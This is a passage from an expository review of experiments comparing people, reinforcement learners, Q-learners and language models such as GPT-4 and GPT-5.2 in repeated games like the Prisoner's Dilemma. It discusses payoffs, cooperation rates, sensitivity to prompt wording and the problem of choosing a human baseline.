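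But the response was weak. In that role, the learner's gambling rate was roughly 7 per cent plus two-thirds of the partner's rate. If a partner gambles 60 per cent of the time, a player earns an average of 1.20 by gambling and 1.00 by playing safe, so a player who knew this would always gamble. The learner would gamble in only 47 per cent of rounds and average 1.09. When one person played safe in every round, the learner in the other role gambled about 70 per cent of the time and earned about 1.70 per round instead of 2.00.

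The next table shows average payoffs per round with a human partner.

| Game and role | People | Reinforcement learner | Experience-weighted attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pursue-Evade, row** | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **Pursue-Evade, column** | −0.67 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| **Gamble-Safe, row** | 0.99 | 0.90 | – |
| **Gamble-Safe, column** | 1.08 | 1.08 | – |

No algorithm earned significantly more than people in the same role, and two earned significantly less: experience-weighted attraction in the column role of Pursue-Evade and the reinforcement learner in the row role of Gamble-Safe. Both earned less than their maximin values (−0.67 and 1.00, respectively), the expected payoffs they could have guaranteed without learning. Shachat and Swarthout attribute these results to the algorithms' weak responses, not to clever play by their human opponents.

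People played much the same whether they faced a person or an algorithm. The clear exception was the row role in Pursue-Evade, where people's choices against both algorithms differed significantly from their choices against a person. The pairs of people in that game had played with cards at a table, not on a computer, so the setting may explain some of the difference.

In an earlier experiment, Shachat and Swarthout had people play Pursue-Evade against programs that chose at random with fixed probabilities. People began to exploit a program only when its probabilities differed from the equilibrium by more than 15 per cent, but many then played only the best response. The algorithms, by contrast, detect even small departures from equilibrium but barely adjust their play in response. A person and an algorithm with the same average payoff may therefore have quite different weaknesses, which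 payoff data alone would not reveal.

### Teaching an algorithm to give way

A person who understands how an algorithm learns can also try to steer it. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) studied this in *Rage Against the Machines*, using a duopoly instead of a game with two or three actions. In each of 40 rounds, a person and a program each decided how much of the same product to make. The price fell as total output rose, and as long as it stayed above zero, each firm's profit was

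(108 − total output) × own output.

In equilibrium, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. If both make only 27, each earns 1,458, but as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each then has an incentive to defect, because it could earn 1,640 by making 40.

People knew that they were playing a program but not which of five learning rules it followed. In a companion paper, *Incentives for Subjects in Internet Experiments*, three of the same researchers (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2008) compared people's profits. The last column shows their estimates converted to profit per round, relative to what people earned against the reinforcement learner.

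| Program's rule | How it chooses its output | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Best response** | Best reply to the person's last output | +257 |
| **Fictitious play** | Best reply to the person's outputs so far | +224 |
| **Trial and error** | Moves 4 units at a time, turning back when profit falls | +89 |
| **Reinforcement** | At random, favouring outputs that have earned more | 0 |
| **Imitation** | Copies whichever firm earned more in the last round | −557 |

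The programs also made some random errors to make their rules harder to guess. Against best response, a person can profit by making 54 units every round. The program's best reply is to make 27, which earns it 729 while the person earns 1,458. People quickly learned this strategy, which is like refusing to swerve in Chicken. Dürsch and colleagues found that the highest profits came against the reinforcement learner, but reaching them took a lot of luck, and people did better on average against best response.

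This tactic fails against an imitator. If the imitator makes 36 units and the person makes 54, the person earns 972 and the imitator earns 648. The imitator then copies the 54, and neither firm earns anything. If the person now cuts output to 27, the imitator earns 1,458 to the person's 729, so it keeps making 54. On average, the imitator earned more than its human opponents, but both earned very little and sometimes made losses, so imitation would be a poor choice for a firm that wants profits.

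Payment also affected how people played. Of the 705 people in the companion paper, 550 played online unpaid, competing only for a place on a public list of high scores. The 50 who earned money in proportion to their profits made about 43 units per round, compared with 48 or 49 in the other groups. Some of the aggression towards the programs therefore probably came from wanting to top a list.

### Human-like and profit-maximising partners

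A program differs from a human partner both in what it is and in how it plays. Blonski and colleagues separated the two in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,847 people online. Mutual cooperation paid 90 points each, mutual defection 40, and defecting on a cooperator 120, which left the cooperator with nothing. Each participant played ten repeated games with one kind of partner, and the researchers told them truthfully which kind it was:

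- **A person:** another participant, with a new partner for each game.
- **An imitator:** a program that picked an earlier participant at random for each game and copied what that person had done in similar situations.
- **An optimiser:** a reinforcement learner that Blonski and colleagues had trained to earn as much as possible against the imitator. It based its moves on the first round and the previous round.

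The table shows how often people cooperated with each partner, followed by that partner's average points per round. The cooperation rates leave out each person's first three games.

| Continuation probability | Person | Imitator | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.40** | 37%, 57 points | 24%, 46 points | 9%, 47 points |
| **0.55** | 46%, 61 points | 28%, 47 points | 7%, 45 points |
| **0.85** | 60%, 70 points | 50%, 63 points | 54%, 56 points |

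Since the imitator played as people do, its lower earnings must come mainly from how people treat a partner they know to be a program. More surprisingly, the optimiser never earned as much as people did with each other, even though it was trained to maximise its payoff, and it earned more than the imitator only at the lowest continuation probability, by one point.

This is probably because the optimiser trained with the imitator, which behaved differently from the people the optimiser later played. The imitator replays the moves of people who were playing other people and, unlike the real participants, does not become less cooperative from one game to the next. At the two lower continuation probabilities, the optimiser never cooperated in the first round. More than half the participants did so in their first game, but hardly any did by the tenth.

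At 0.85, the optimiser always opened with cooperation but did little to deter defection. It averaged 56 points, while its partners averaged 87. A gap that large means people defected while the optimiser cooperated in at least a quarter of rounds. At 0.40 and 0.55, the optimiser had earned more than its partners, who averaged only 37. Changing the expected length of the game therefore reversed which side earned more.

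### Q-learners and people across twelve games

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, varied both the reward for cooperation and the likely length of the game. They compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learners, so no person played an algorithm. Like Sarsa, a Q-learner updates a single value after each round, that of the action it has just taken in the current state:

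new value = (1−α) × old value + α × (payoff + δ × best value in the next state),

where α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor, which corresponds to the continuation probability in the games between people. Mutual defection paid 25 each, and defecting on a cooperator paid 50 and left the cooperator with 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48.

Each cell gives the cooperation rates, in per cent, of people, standard Q-learners, and Q-learners that explored about fifty times as much during training.

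| Discount factor | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 8, 0, 0 | 21, 0, 0 | 45, 3, 0 |
| **0.75** | 19, 0, 0 | 60, 0, 0 | 68, 31, 27 |
| **0.90** | 36, 9, 0 | 80, 39, 20 | 89, 66, 81 |
| **0.95** | 52, 38, 8 | 83, 55, 85 | 88, 60, 91 |

People cooperated more than the standard Q-learners in all twelve games, although four of the differences are not statistically significant. With more exploration, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people in the two most favourable games, but in most of the others exploration lowered their cooperation or left it at zero. Changing only the discount factor can change the result of the comparison. With a reward of 40, the exploratory version cooperated about as much as people did when the discount factor was 0.95, but people cooperated four times as often when it was 0.90.

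The 2014 comparison used one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with one set of payoffs and one range of lengths. People and algorithms could rank differently in a version with a smaller reward or a shorter expected length.

#### How the two kinds of player punish

People who cooperated used mainly tit for tat, Grim or variants of them. In the four games with the highest rewards and discount factors, these made up 83 to 95 per cent of the strategies that Kasberger and colleagues estimated. Q-learners used tit for tat less often and hardly ever learned Grim. Many learned win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round. If two players use this strategy and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, whereas a pair using Grim never does.

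With a reward of 48 and a discount factor of at least 0.90, more than half the standard Q-learners learned to cooperate only after both players had defected. Kasberger and colleagues call this strategy win-shift, lose-shift. When both players use it, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each averages 36.5. A partner who always defects alternates between 50 and 25 and averages 37.5, while the algorithm's average drops to 18.5. The strategy therefore doesn't discourage defection, and a person who discovered this could exploit it indefinitely.

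How the algorithms punished also depended on how they trained. In the main experiment, each Q-learner had the same partner throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues instead rotated partners within groups of ten, as experimenters do with people, win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and Grim became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation fell below 10 per cent except in the two most favourable games.

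### Training before play and learning during play

The Q-learners trained until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion. At ten seconds each, 100 million rounds would take a person more than thirty years. Kasberger and colleagues then stopped the learning and measured cooperation over the next 1,000 rounds, whereas the human figures include the rounds in which people were still working out how to play.

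In the 2014 study, S++ and the model-based learner had to adapt to an unfamiliar partner within about fifty rounds. A Q-learner's moves are mostly random early in training, so we cannot infer how it would play in that time from a cooperation rate of 60 per cent after millions of rounds of training.

Training algorithms in advance does not by itself make the comparison with people unfair. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people come to the laboratory with experience too, having learned to cooperate throughout their lives. A company that uses a pricing algorithm will also care more about how it behaves after training than in its first fifty rounds. But people gain their experience with many different partners, whereas Kasberger and colleagues trained each standard Q-learner with a single partner and tested it with the same one. Its cooperation rate therefore shows how well the two algorithms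 had adjusted to each other, and does not show how well either would adjust to a new partner.

Blonski and colleagues' optimiser played against people it had not played before, and its training on human data did not prepare it for people who changed their behaviour once they knew what they were playing against. Shachat and Swarthout fitted their algorithms' parameters to human play in advance but let the algorithms' scores keep changing during the session, so their method falls between the two approaches. Comparing any of these results with a human baseline requires knowing how many rounds the algorithm had played beforehand, against whom, and whether it was still learning when the scoring began.

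## Language models as players

Like the Q-learners, a language model such as GPT-5.2 has finished its training before a game begins, but it has not practised the game against a partner. It was trained to predict text and to work as an assistant. To have it play, researchers describe the game in words and ask for a move.

### How a model plays and in what sense it learns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used the following procedure:

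1. A program turns the payoff table into sentences that give both players' points for each pair of choices.
2. It adds the choices and points from all earlier rounds and asks for the next choice. The whole text is the prompt.
3. The model answers with a single letter.
4. The program adds the new round to the history and sends the longer prompt.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text, stay the same throughout the game. Only the prompt changes, and without the history of earlier rounds in it, the model could not adapt to its partner. Computer scientists call this kind of adaptation in-context learning.

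The model-based reinforcement learner from the 2014 study reduces the history to counts, estimates probabilities from them and computes the best reply. A researcher can inspect its estimate at any time, and if the estimate is right, so is the reply. A language model keeps no separate estimate to inspect, and nothing in its design ensures that it chooses a good reply.

Language models and model-based learners learn in the same basic sense. In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play, and each of these players follows one strategy for the whole game. A player learns if its strategy produces moves better adapted to the partner's play as the history grows. This follows from the design of a model-based learner, at least when the partner has fixed habits, but researchers have to test whether a language model learns in this way.

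The tests give mixed results. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that the models responded within a few rounds when a partner switched strategies during a game. The model-based learner can take much longer to revise a firm estimate. *Effect of Private Deliberation* found that GPT-4 was poor at identifying its opponent's type and at choosing at random with given probabilities. Poor randomization would matter in Shapley's game, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

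### GPT-4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes

Akata and colleagues had five models play each other in 1,224 games of ten rounds, drawn from six families of 2×2 games. They divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted purely for its benefit. GPT-4 had the highest overall score.

| Family | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| **Win-win** | 0.992 |
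| **Prisoner's Dilemma family** | 0.871 |
| **Unfair** | 0.836 |
| **Cyclic** | 0.806 |
| **Biased** | 0.798 |
| **Second best** | 0.763 |

Akata and colleagues conclude that language models do well in games that reward self-interest and worse in those that require coordination. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because a score of 1 means something different in each family of games. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma they studied more closely, players got 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. Two players who always cooperated would therefore each have a score of only 0.80, while a player who always exploited its partner would have a score of 1.

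In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again once its partner had defected, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but it also earned more points. Defecting against a partner who always cooperates earns 90 points over the nine remaining rounds, while cooperating earns 72. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how this partner would play, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the best response. Tests with a partner who cooperates whatever happens therefore can't show whether a player is being vengeful or exploiting the partner.

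GPT-4's play was more clearly a mistake in the Battle of the Sexes. In this game, two players earn 10 and 7 points if they both choose football, 7 and 10 if they both choose ballet, and nothing if they choose differently. People often take turns getting their favourite. When its partner was programmed to alternate, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time and averaged 5 points per round. It would have averaged 8.5 by alternating with its partner.

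GPT-4 could predict the alternation, however. When asked for its partner's next move, it answered correctly from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it only watched two other players play the same game. Akata and colleagues then had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting, and it began to alternate in the fifth round. The ordinary version had to answer immediately with one letter, so it may have struggled partly because it had no room to work out a reply. Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps by default.

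### Experiments in which people play with a model

Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds each of the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-4. One group played with the ordinary version and the other with a version that predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. In the Battle of the Sexes, the predicting version coordinated with people more often, and people earned significantly more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it raised mutual cooperation slightly, but people's scores did not differ significantly. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human. No participants played each other, so the experiment compares two versions of GPT-4 and has no human baseline.

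The table compares this experiment with two others discussed earlier in connection with the bot label. It gives the human players' cooperation rates where the researchers report them.

| | Akata and colleagues | *When Trust Collides* | Anwar and Georgalos |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 |
| **Participants** | 195 | 30 | 234, of whom 54 played each other |
| **Games** | Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, 10 rounds each | Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 rounds under each of three labels | Seven Prisoner's Dilemmas, 5 rounds each on average |
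| **What people heard about the partner** | Could be a person or a machine | A person, a rule-based program or a language model | The truth |
| **Payment** | £3, plus up to £2 by score | By score | £5, plus the score from one game |
| **People's cooperation** | – | 54.0%, 47.5% and 47.7%, in the order of the labels | 49% without chat, 84% with one chat per game, 85% with a chat every round; 76% with a person and a chat every round |

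In *When Trust Collides*, the partner was GPT-4 Turbo under all three labels, so again nobody played with a real person. The drop of about six percentage points therefore shows the effect of the label, as in the 2019 experiment with S++. The preference for the supposed human came mainly from the 15 men in the sample.

Anwar and Georgalos did include such games. When players could chat before every round, both players cooperated in 83.2 per cent of rounds when a person played GPT-5.2, and in 69.0 per cent when two people played each other. This gap overstates the difference in people's behaviour, because a partner who rarely defects raises joint cooperation even if the person plays no differently. People's own cooperation rates differed by only 8.4 points (p = 0.051), and by 3.0 points in the last three games.

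Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of games with GPT-5.2, and the person had almost always defected first. The model often kept punishing the person until the end of the game, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was as unforgiving as GPT-4. Tit for tat best fitted its moves in these games in an estimated 90 per cent of cases, and a player who copies their partner's moves will also defect until the end if the partner keeps defecting.

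GPT-5.2 wrote its own messages, whereas S# chose from a script tied to its next moves. In the games with repeated chat, 64 per cent of GPT-5.2's messages threatened to punish defection, compared with under 2 per cent of people's messages. Anwar and Georgalos looked at 108 such threats made just after the partner had defected, nearly all of which must have come from the model. The player then defected in only half of these cases. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the threats were largely bluff, but some may have been warnings about the next defection, combined with an offer to start again. Players kept 94 to 98 per cent of their promises to cooperate if the partner did.

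### Why it matters that the human baseline is live

Anwar and Georgalos's study also shows how much the results can depend on where the human baseline comes from. In the first version, dated March 2026, they had no human pairs of their own, so they compared their participants with 108 people from an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), who had played each other with the same payoffs and continuation probability. They concluded that cooperation between people became almost complete, while cooperation with the AI levelled off at a lower level.

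They then ran their own sessions between people. The next table shows how often people cooperated when they could chat before every round.

| Partner | People's cooperation |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 84.7% |
| **A person, in the new sessions** | 76.3% |
| **A person, in the 2024 data** | 89.7% |

People cooperated less with the model than people did with each other in the older experiment, but at least as much as people did with each other in the new sessions. One obvious difference between the two experiments is that the older one randomly reversed one move in ten. These reversals should make cooperation harder, so they can't explain why the earlier participants cooperated more. Some other difference between the participants or the sessions must have outweighed their effect.

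Live sessions avoid most such differences, but Anwar and Georgalos ran no silent games between people, so they have no live baseline for the condition closest to the 2014 study. People cooperated in 26 per cent of silent rounds in the older data and in 49 per cent when they played GPT-5.2, but Anwar and Georgalos warn against comparing these levels.

Many studies of language models involve no new human participants. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists the source of the human baseline in a series of comparisons, several of which relied on published results. Comparisons with published results can show whether a model responds to a change in the game in the same direction as people do. They are much weaker evidence that the model cooperates more or less than people would in the same session.

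### People and models against the same opponents

Another approach is to have people and models play separately against the same program. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with the inspection game, a 2×2 game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. An algorithm that adapted to its opponent played the employer for 150 rounds. The 67 people played in a laboratory and believed their opponent was another person.

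The table shows the average points per round for each model, with and without a request to predict the employer's choice first.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 26.6 | – |
| **GPT-4.1** | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| **DeepSeek** | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 and the predicting version of GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly from people in earnings, and all the others earned less than people. The confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 0.57 standard deviations below people to 0.05 above, so GPT-5 may have done moderately worse.

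Every model earned more when it predicted its opponent's action before choosing its own, but the higher payoffs don't prove that the models understood their opponents. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet Gemini's payoff rose by more than half. A player can also do better against an adaptive opponent by being harder to predict, and the groups that switched actions more often did tend to earn more.

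People's choices best matched a model in which a player considers both the opponent's past choices and how its own moves will influence the opponent. Fictitious play, which only tracks the opponent's past choices, matched them less well.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used a larger set of opponents in repeated rock, paper, scissors. Its human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played against 15 programs. The language models played 20 games of 300 rounds against each program, and the frontier models won more often than people did. The age of the human data is less of a problem here because the programs have not changed. But players win these games by outguessing their opponent, so neither experiment shows how well a model finds a compromise.

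### Famous games in the training text

A language model's training data probably includes thousands of descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, along with advice on how to play it, whereas a human player may only have heard of it. If the model recognises the game, it may reproduce a well-known strategy without working out whether that strategy suits the payoffs or the partner.

As a precaution, researchers usually replace the familiar names of the actions. Akata and colleagues called the actions J and F, and *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, presented them as a choice between a green and a blue project. Sohail and colleagues replaced rock, paper and scissors with J, Q and Z because models choose some of the original names more often than others. Renaming the actions removes the effect of the original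 names, but a model can still identify the Prisoner's Dilemma from the order of its payoffs.

A better test is to change the payoffs and see whether the model's play changes sensibly. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, set the reward for mutual cooperation at 10 and the payoff for mutual defection at x. A player who defected against a cooperator received 10 + x, and the cooperator received nothing. As x rises towards 10, cooperation becomes riskier and its advantage over mutual defection shrinks. GPT-5 cooperated less as x rose and came close to always defecting at very high values. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy for every value below 10, which suggests a fixed habit.

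Claude Sonnet 4's habit was to cooperate except immediately after being exploited. The standard payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 for being exploited. A partner who always defects would therefore alternate between 5 and 1 points and average 3, the same as under steady mutual cooperation, while Claude would average only 0.5. Because the defector gets the 5 first, it earns more than it would by cooperating whenever the game stops after an odd number of rounds. Pal and colleagues accordingly found that this strategy is in equilibrium with itself only if the game never ends.

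Researchers can also test predictions in games that nobody has yet studied. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) first compares models with existing human results, then publishes predictions for new payoff tables before anyone had collected human data on them. Because the models cannot have read results that did not yet exist, new human sessions with these tables would show whether the models do more than repeat published findings.

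### Sensitivity to wording

In their main tests, Pal and colleagues asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, rather than having it play whole games. They asked each question 50 times. The answers give a complete strategy for a player who remembers one round, and make it easy to see how a change in wording affects that strategy.

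With the original prompt, which described the goal as collecting points, all five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost always. This is a serious problem for comparisons with people, because many participants cooperate even though experimenters usually pay them by score. Telling a model to maximise its score can therefore make it defect more than people with a seemingly equivalent incentive. *When Trust Collides* gave its model that goal.

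Even a neutral description of the game's length can change how a model plays. Llama 3.3 often forgave defection when the prompt mentioned "several rounds", but it switched to Grim when the prompt gave a stopping probability, even one of only 1 per cent. An older paper, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, tested single-round games. GPT-4 cooperated in a story about friends and gave the lack of a second chance as a reason, although game theorists would normally treat it as a reason to defect.

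Researchers check for such effects by rewriting the prompt while keeping the game the same. Akata and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, changed their letters, expressed payoffs as points, dollars or coins, and added cover stories such as a cooking competition. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all versions. Several smaller models had chosen whichever option came first more than 95 per cent of the time, and Akata and colleagues left them out of the main tests. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) systematically varies the model's assigned persona, the description of the game and the format of the history, with 30 simulations of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma for each version.

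Repeating one prompt many times shows how random a model's answers are, but not whether it would behave the same way under another reasonable description of the game. Fifty runs of one model use the same weights and the same text, so they lack the differences in history and temperament found among fifty people.

People also respond to wording, so a model that does so is not necessarily a worse player. But a researcher comparing models with people has to show that the result does not depend on one particular prompt.

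### Models that companies replace

Anyone can still run the S++ algorithm from 2014, and it plays the same way. Companies, however, replace their language models within months and may withdraw the old ones, so researchers may be unable to repeat a published experiment with the same model.

Of the models reported on here, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2 are several generations old. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also have successors, as do GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 by December 2026.

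Some conclusions have already changed. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not adjust its play in the last round and suggested that it may be unable to reason backwards from the end of a game. When Pal and colleagues told five newer models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated until the last round and then defected. The other four cooperated throughout, although defecting in the last round would have earned them more. The studies used different prompts, so the change may not be due to the model alone.

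To separate the two, a researcher has to give the old and new versions the same prompts. Anwar and Georgalos made this easier by using one dated version of GPT-5.2 in all sessions and recording its settings, but this only helps while the company still offers that version. Researchers can avoid the problem by using models with public weights, since they can keep a copy. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used five small models of this kind, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that all of them cooperated at a different rate from people. Its results are easier to reproduce, but they are weak evidence about the much stronger models that people are likely to meet.

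## How far the results apply to live interaction with people

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues set out to test how well algorithms interact with people "in real time". The phrase can mean at least three things:

- **Fast learning:** the program adapts to a new partner within tens of rounds.
- **Fast answers:** the program makes each move without a noticeable delay.
- **Continuous action:** both players can change what they are doing at any moment, while the other is also acting.

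The comparisons of people with S++, S# and language models test how quickly players learn, but not how quickly they move. The game waits for each move, so a slow program loses no points. Outside the laboratory, delay could matter. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), people playing repeated games took an average of 1.3 seconds to choose. A language model that reasons for ten seconds before every move would feel slow to such a partner.

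In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines*, people acted continuously, moving a manual control while the machine adjusted its own action in small time steps. The researchers varied how quickly the machine adjusted. At the slowest setting it held its equilibrium action, at the fastest it jumped straight to its best response, and in between it moved gradually towards lower costs. Play converged to game-theoretic equilibria. But every person's partner was a machine, so the experiment has no human baseline.

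### The Prisoner's Dilemma in continuous time

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) measured how pairs of people play when neither has to wait for the other. Students played 60-second games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new randomly chosen partner each time. Either player could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment, and the computer responded to each switch within a twentieth of a second. In other sessions, they divided the minute into eight rounds or counted only the players' final choices.

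A player earned 10 points for a full minute of mutual cooperation and none for a full minute of being exploited. The table shows the median rate of mutual cooperation for four combinations of the other two payoffs, leaving out each person's first twelve games.

| Defecting on a cooperator | Mutual defection | Continuous | Eight rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
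| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |

On this scale, the payoffs in the 2014 version of the game are 16.7 for defecting on a cooperator and 3.3 for mutual defection, so it is closest to the combination of 18 and 4.

Quick reactions help sustain cooperation because they leave a defector little time to gain. The median player took 0.62 seconds to answer a defection. With payoffs of 18 and 4, a defector earns 8 points per minute more than by cooperating until the partner reacts, which comes to 8 × 0.62/60 = 0.08 points. Once both defect, each loses 6 points per minute compared with cooperation, so the gain is gone after another 0.83 seconds. If the partner would otherwise have cooperated to the end, defecting raises a player's score only in the last second and a half. When the minute is divided into eight rounds, the partner cannot react for 7.5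 seconds, so the defector gains 1 point and defecting raises the score in the last two rounds.

Offering to cooperate also becomes less risky, because a player can withdraw a failed offer almost at once. Of the pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation, 95 per cent reached it, in a median time of 2.89 seconds.

Friedman and Oprea also calculated how much a player can lose by cooperating until the partner defects. Let x be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, y the payoff for mutual defection, and τ the reaction time as a share of the game. While reacting, the player gets nothing instead of y. It has also missed the chance to defect just before the partner did, which would have earned an extra x − 10 for the same length of time. Compared with the best response, it therefore loses at most

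(x + y − 10)τ.

With payoffs of 18 and 4, a player who does not defect early can lose 0.12 points in continuous time and 1.5 points with eight rounds. A player who does not mind losing 0.12 points out of 10 has little reason to defect early, so the argument that cooperation must unravel from the last round backwards is much weaker in continuous time. The median pair cooperated until a few seconds before the end, although everyone could see the clock.

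In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) tested whether knowing when a game will end affects cooperation. Each of 240 people, mostly students in Bologna, played 23 games and could switch actions up to six or seven times a second. In some sessions the games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, and in others they ended at random after an average of 20 or 60 seconds. The table shows the median cooperation rates.

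| Ending | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | 79% | 84% |
| **Random** | 47% | 85% |

In short games, people cooperated much less when the ending was random. Earlier researchers had found the opposite in games with rounds. Bigoni and colleagues explain this by how people learn. A defector profits until the partner reacts, and a very short game ends before mutual defection has reduced the defector's earnings much. With their random ending, about 22 per cent of games averaging 20 seconds would end within five seconds. People therefore saw defection succeed more often and took longer to give it up. In further sessions, the games varied in length but players knew each length in advance. Comparing these with the random-ending sessions suggested that unpredictability slowed the move to cooperation more than variation in length did.

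In the 60-second continuous games with a known ending, players cooperated for longer as they gained experience, whereas in games with rounds people learn to defect earlier. Cooperation broke down for good an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games, but only 7.1 seconds in the last five. Researchers therefore cannot apply a human baseline from games with rounds to continuous play. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues hid the end of the game to prevent late defections, but doing so in a short continuous game could reduce cooperation.

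A program's speed would change the incentives again. A person gains almost nothing by defecting if the program responds within milliseconds, but the program could also exploit the person's slower reactions. One of Friedman and Oprea's participants repeatedly defected for an instant and returned to cooperation before the partner could respond, earning a fraction of a penny each time, until the partner retaliated. A program could do this far more precisely. Researchers would have to test the program both at full speed and with a human reaction time to separate the effects of its strategy from those of its speed.

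A learner that explores at random might do better in continuous play. After defections that came more than ten seconds before the end, 85 per cent of pairs eventually returned to mutual cooperation. An accidental defection that lasts half a second would probably do less damage than one that lasts a whole round.

### How the human baseline moves

Even in games played in rounds, people's cooperation varies so much with the conditions that there is no single human standard for an algorithm to match. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas each. Kasberger and colleagues later used the same payoffs in their comparison with Q-learners. The table shows how often people cooperated.

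| Reward for mutual cooperation | Continuation probability | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **32** | 0.50 | 28% | 10% |
| **32** | 0.75 | 22% | 20% |
| **40** | 0.50 | 40% | 18% |
| **40** | 0.75 | 26% | 59% |
| **48** | 0.50 | 41% | 35% |
| **48** | 0.75 | 56% | 76% |

With a reward of 40, beginners cooperated less when the game was likely to last longer, but over the whole session people cooperated more than three times as often in the longer games. The pooled data in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2016 survey follow the same pattern. For one set of payoffs, their statistical model predicts that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in a person's first game and from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth.

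Errors also change the baseline rate of human cooperation. Fudenberg and colleagues told their participants that the computer would reverse each move with a certain probability. Players saw the move that resulted but not the one their partner had intended. With the highest reward for cooperation and a continuation probability of 7/8, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight.

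The participants in 2014 played each game once, so their rate of mutual cooperation, less than 30 per cent across the four games, is a baseline for beginners. When Friedman and Oprea divided their one-minute game into 60 rounds, with payoffs similar to those of the 2014 Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation came close to the 89 per cent reached in continuous time. The two experiments differ in several ways, including whether players knew when the game would end, but practice may well explain part of the gap.

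Suppose people cooperate with an algorithm 45 per cent of the time when the reward is 40 and the continuation probability is 0.75. That is much more often than beginners cooperate with a human partner (26 per cent), but less often than people cooperate with one over a full session (59 per cent). Comparing the algorithm's old score with a new human baseline wouldn't show which partner does better, because practised people may also cooperate more with the algorithm. Researchers would need to rerun both the human-algorithm and the human-human games with practised players. Practice may also favour people, who carry lessons from one partner to the next, while S++ starts each game afresh.

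The human players used as a baseline are also far from perfect. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment with Grim robots, only 1 to 2 per cent of people played exactly as a payoff-maximising player would.

### Why no learner can cooperate with every partner

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded that new algorithms seemed to be gaining the ability to perform as well as people when playing with "arbitrary associates". That phrase can't be taken completely literally, because Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that every learner does badly with some partner, even if it considers only partners who forgive early mistakes.

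Loftin and Oliehoek study a learner that plays an infinitely repeated game with a known payoff table and an unknown partner. The learner has a set of experts, each of which always plays the same action in the proof. They measure the learner's adaptive regret, which is essentially what Crandall calls disappointment.

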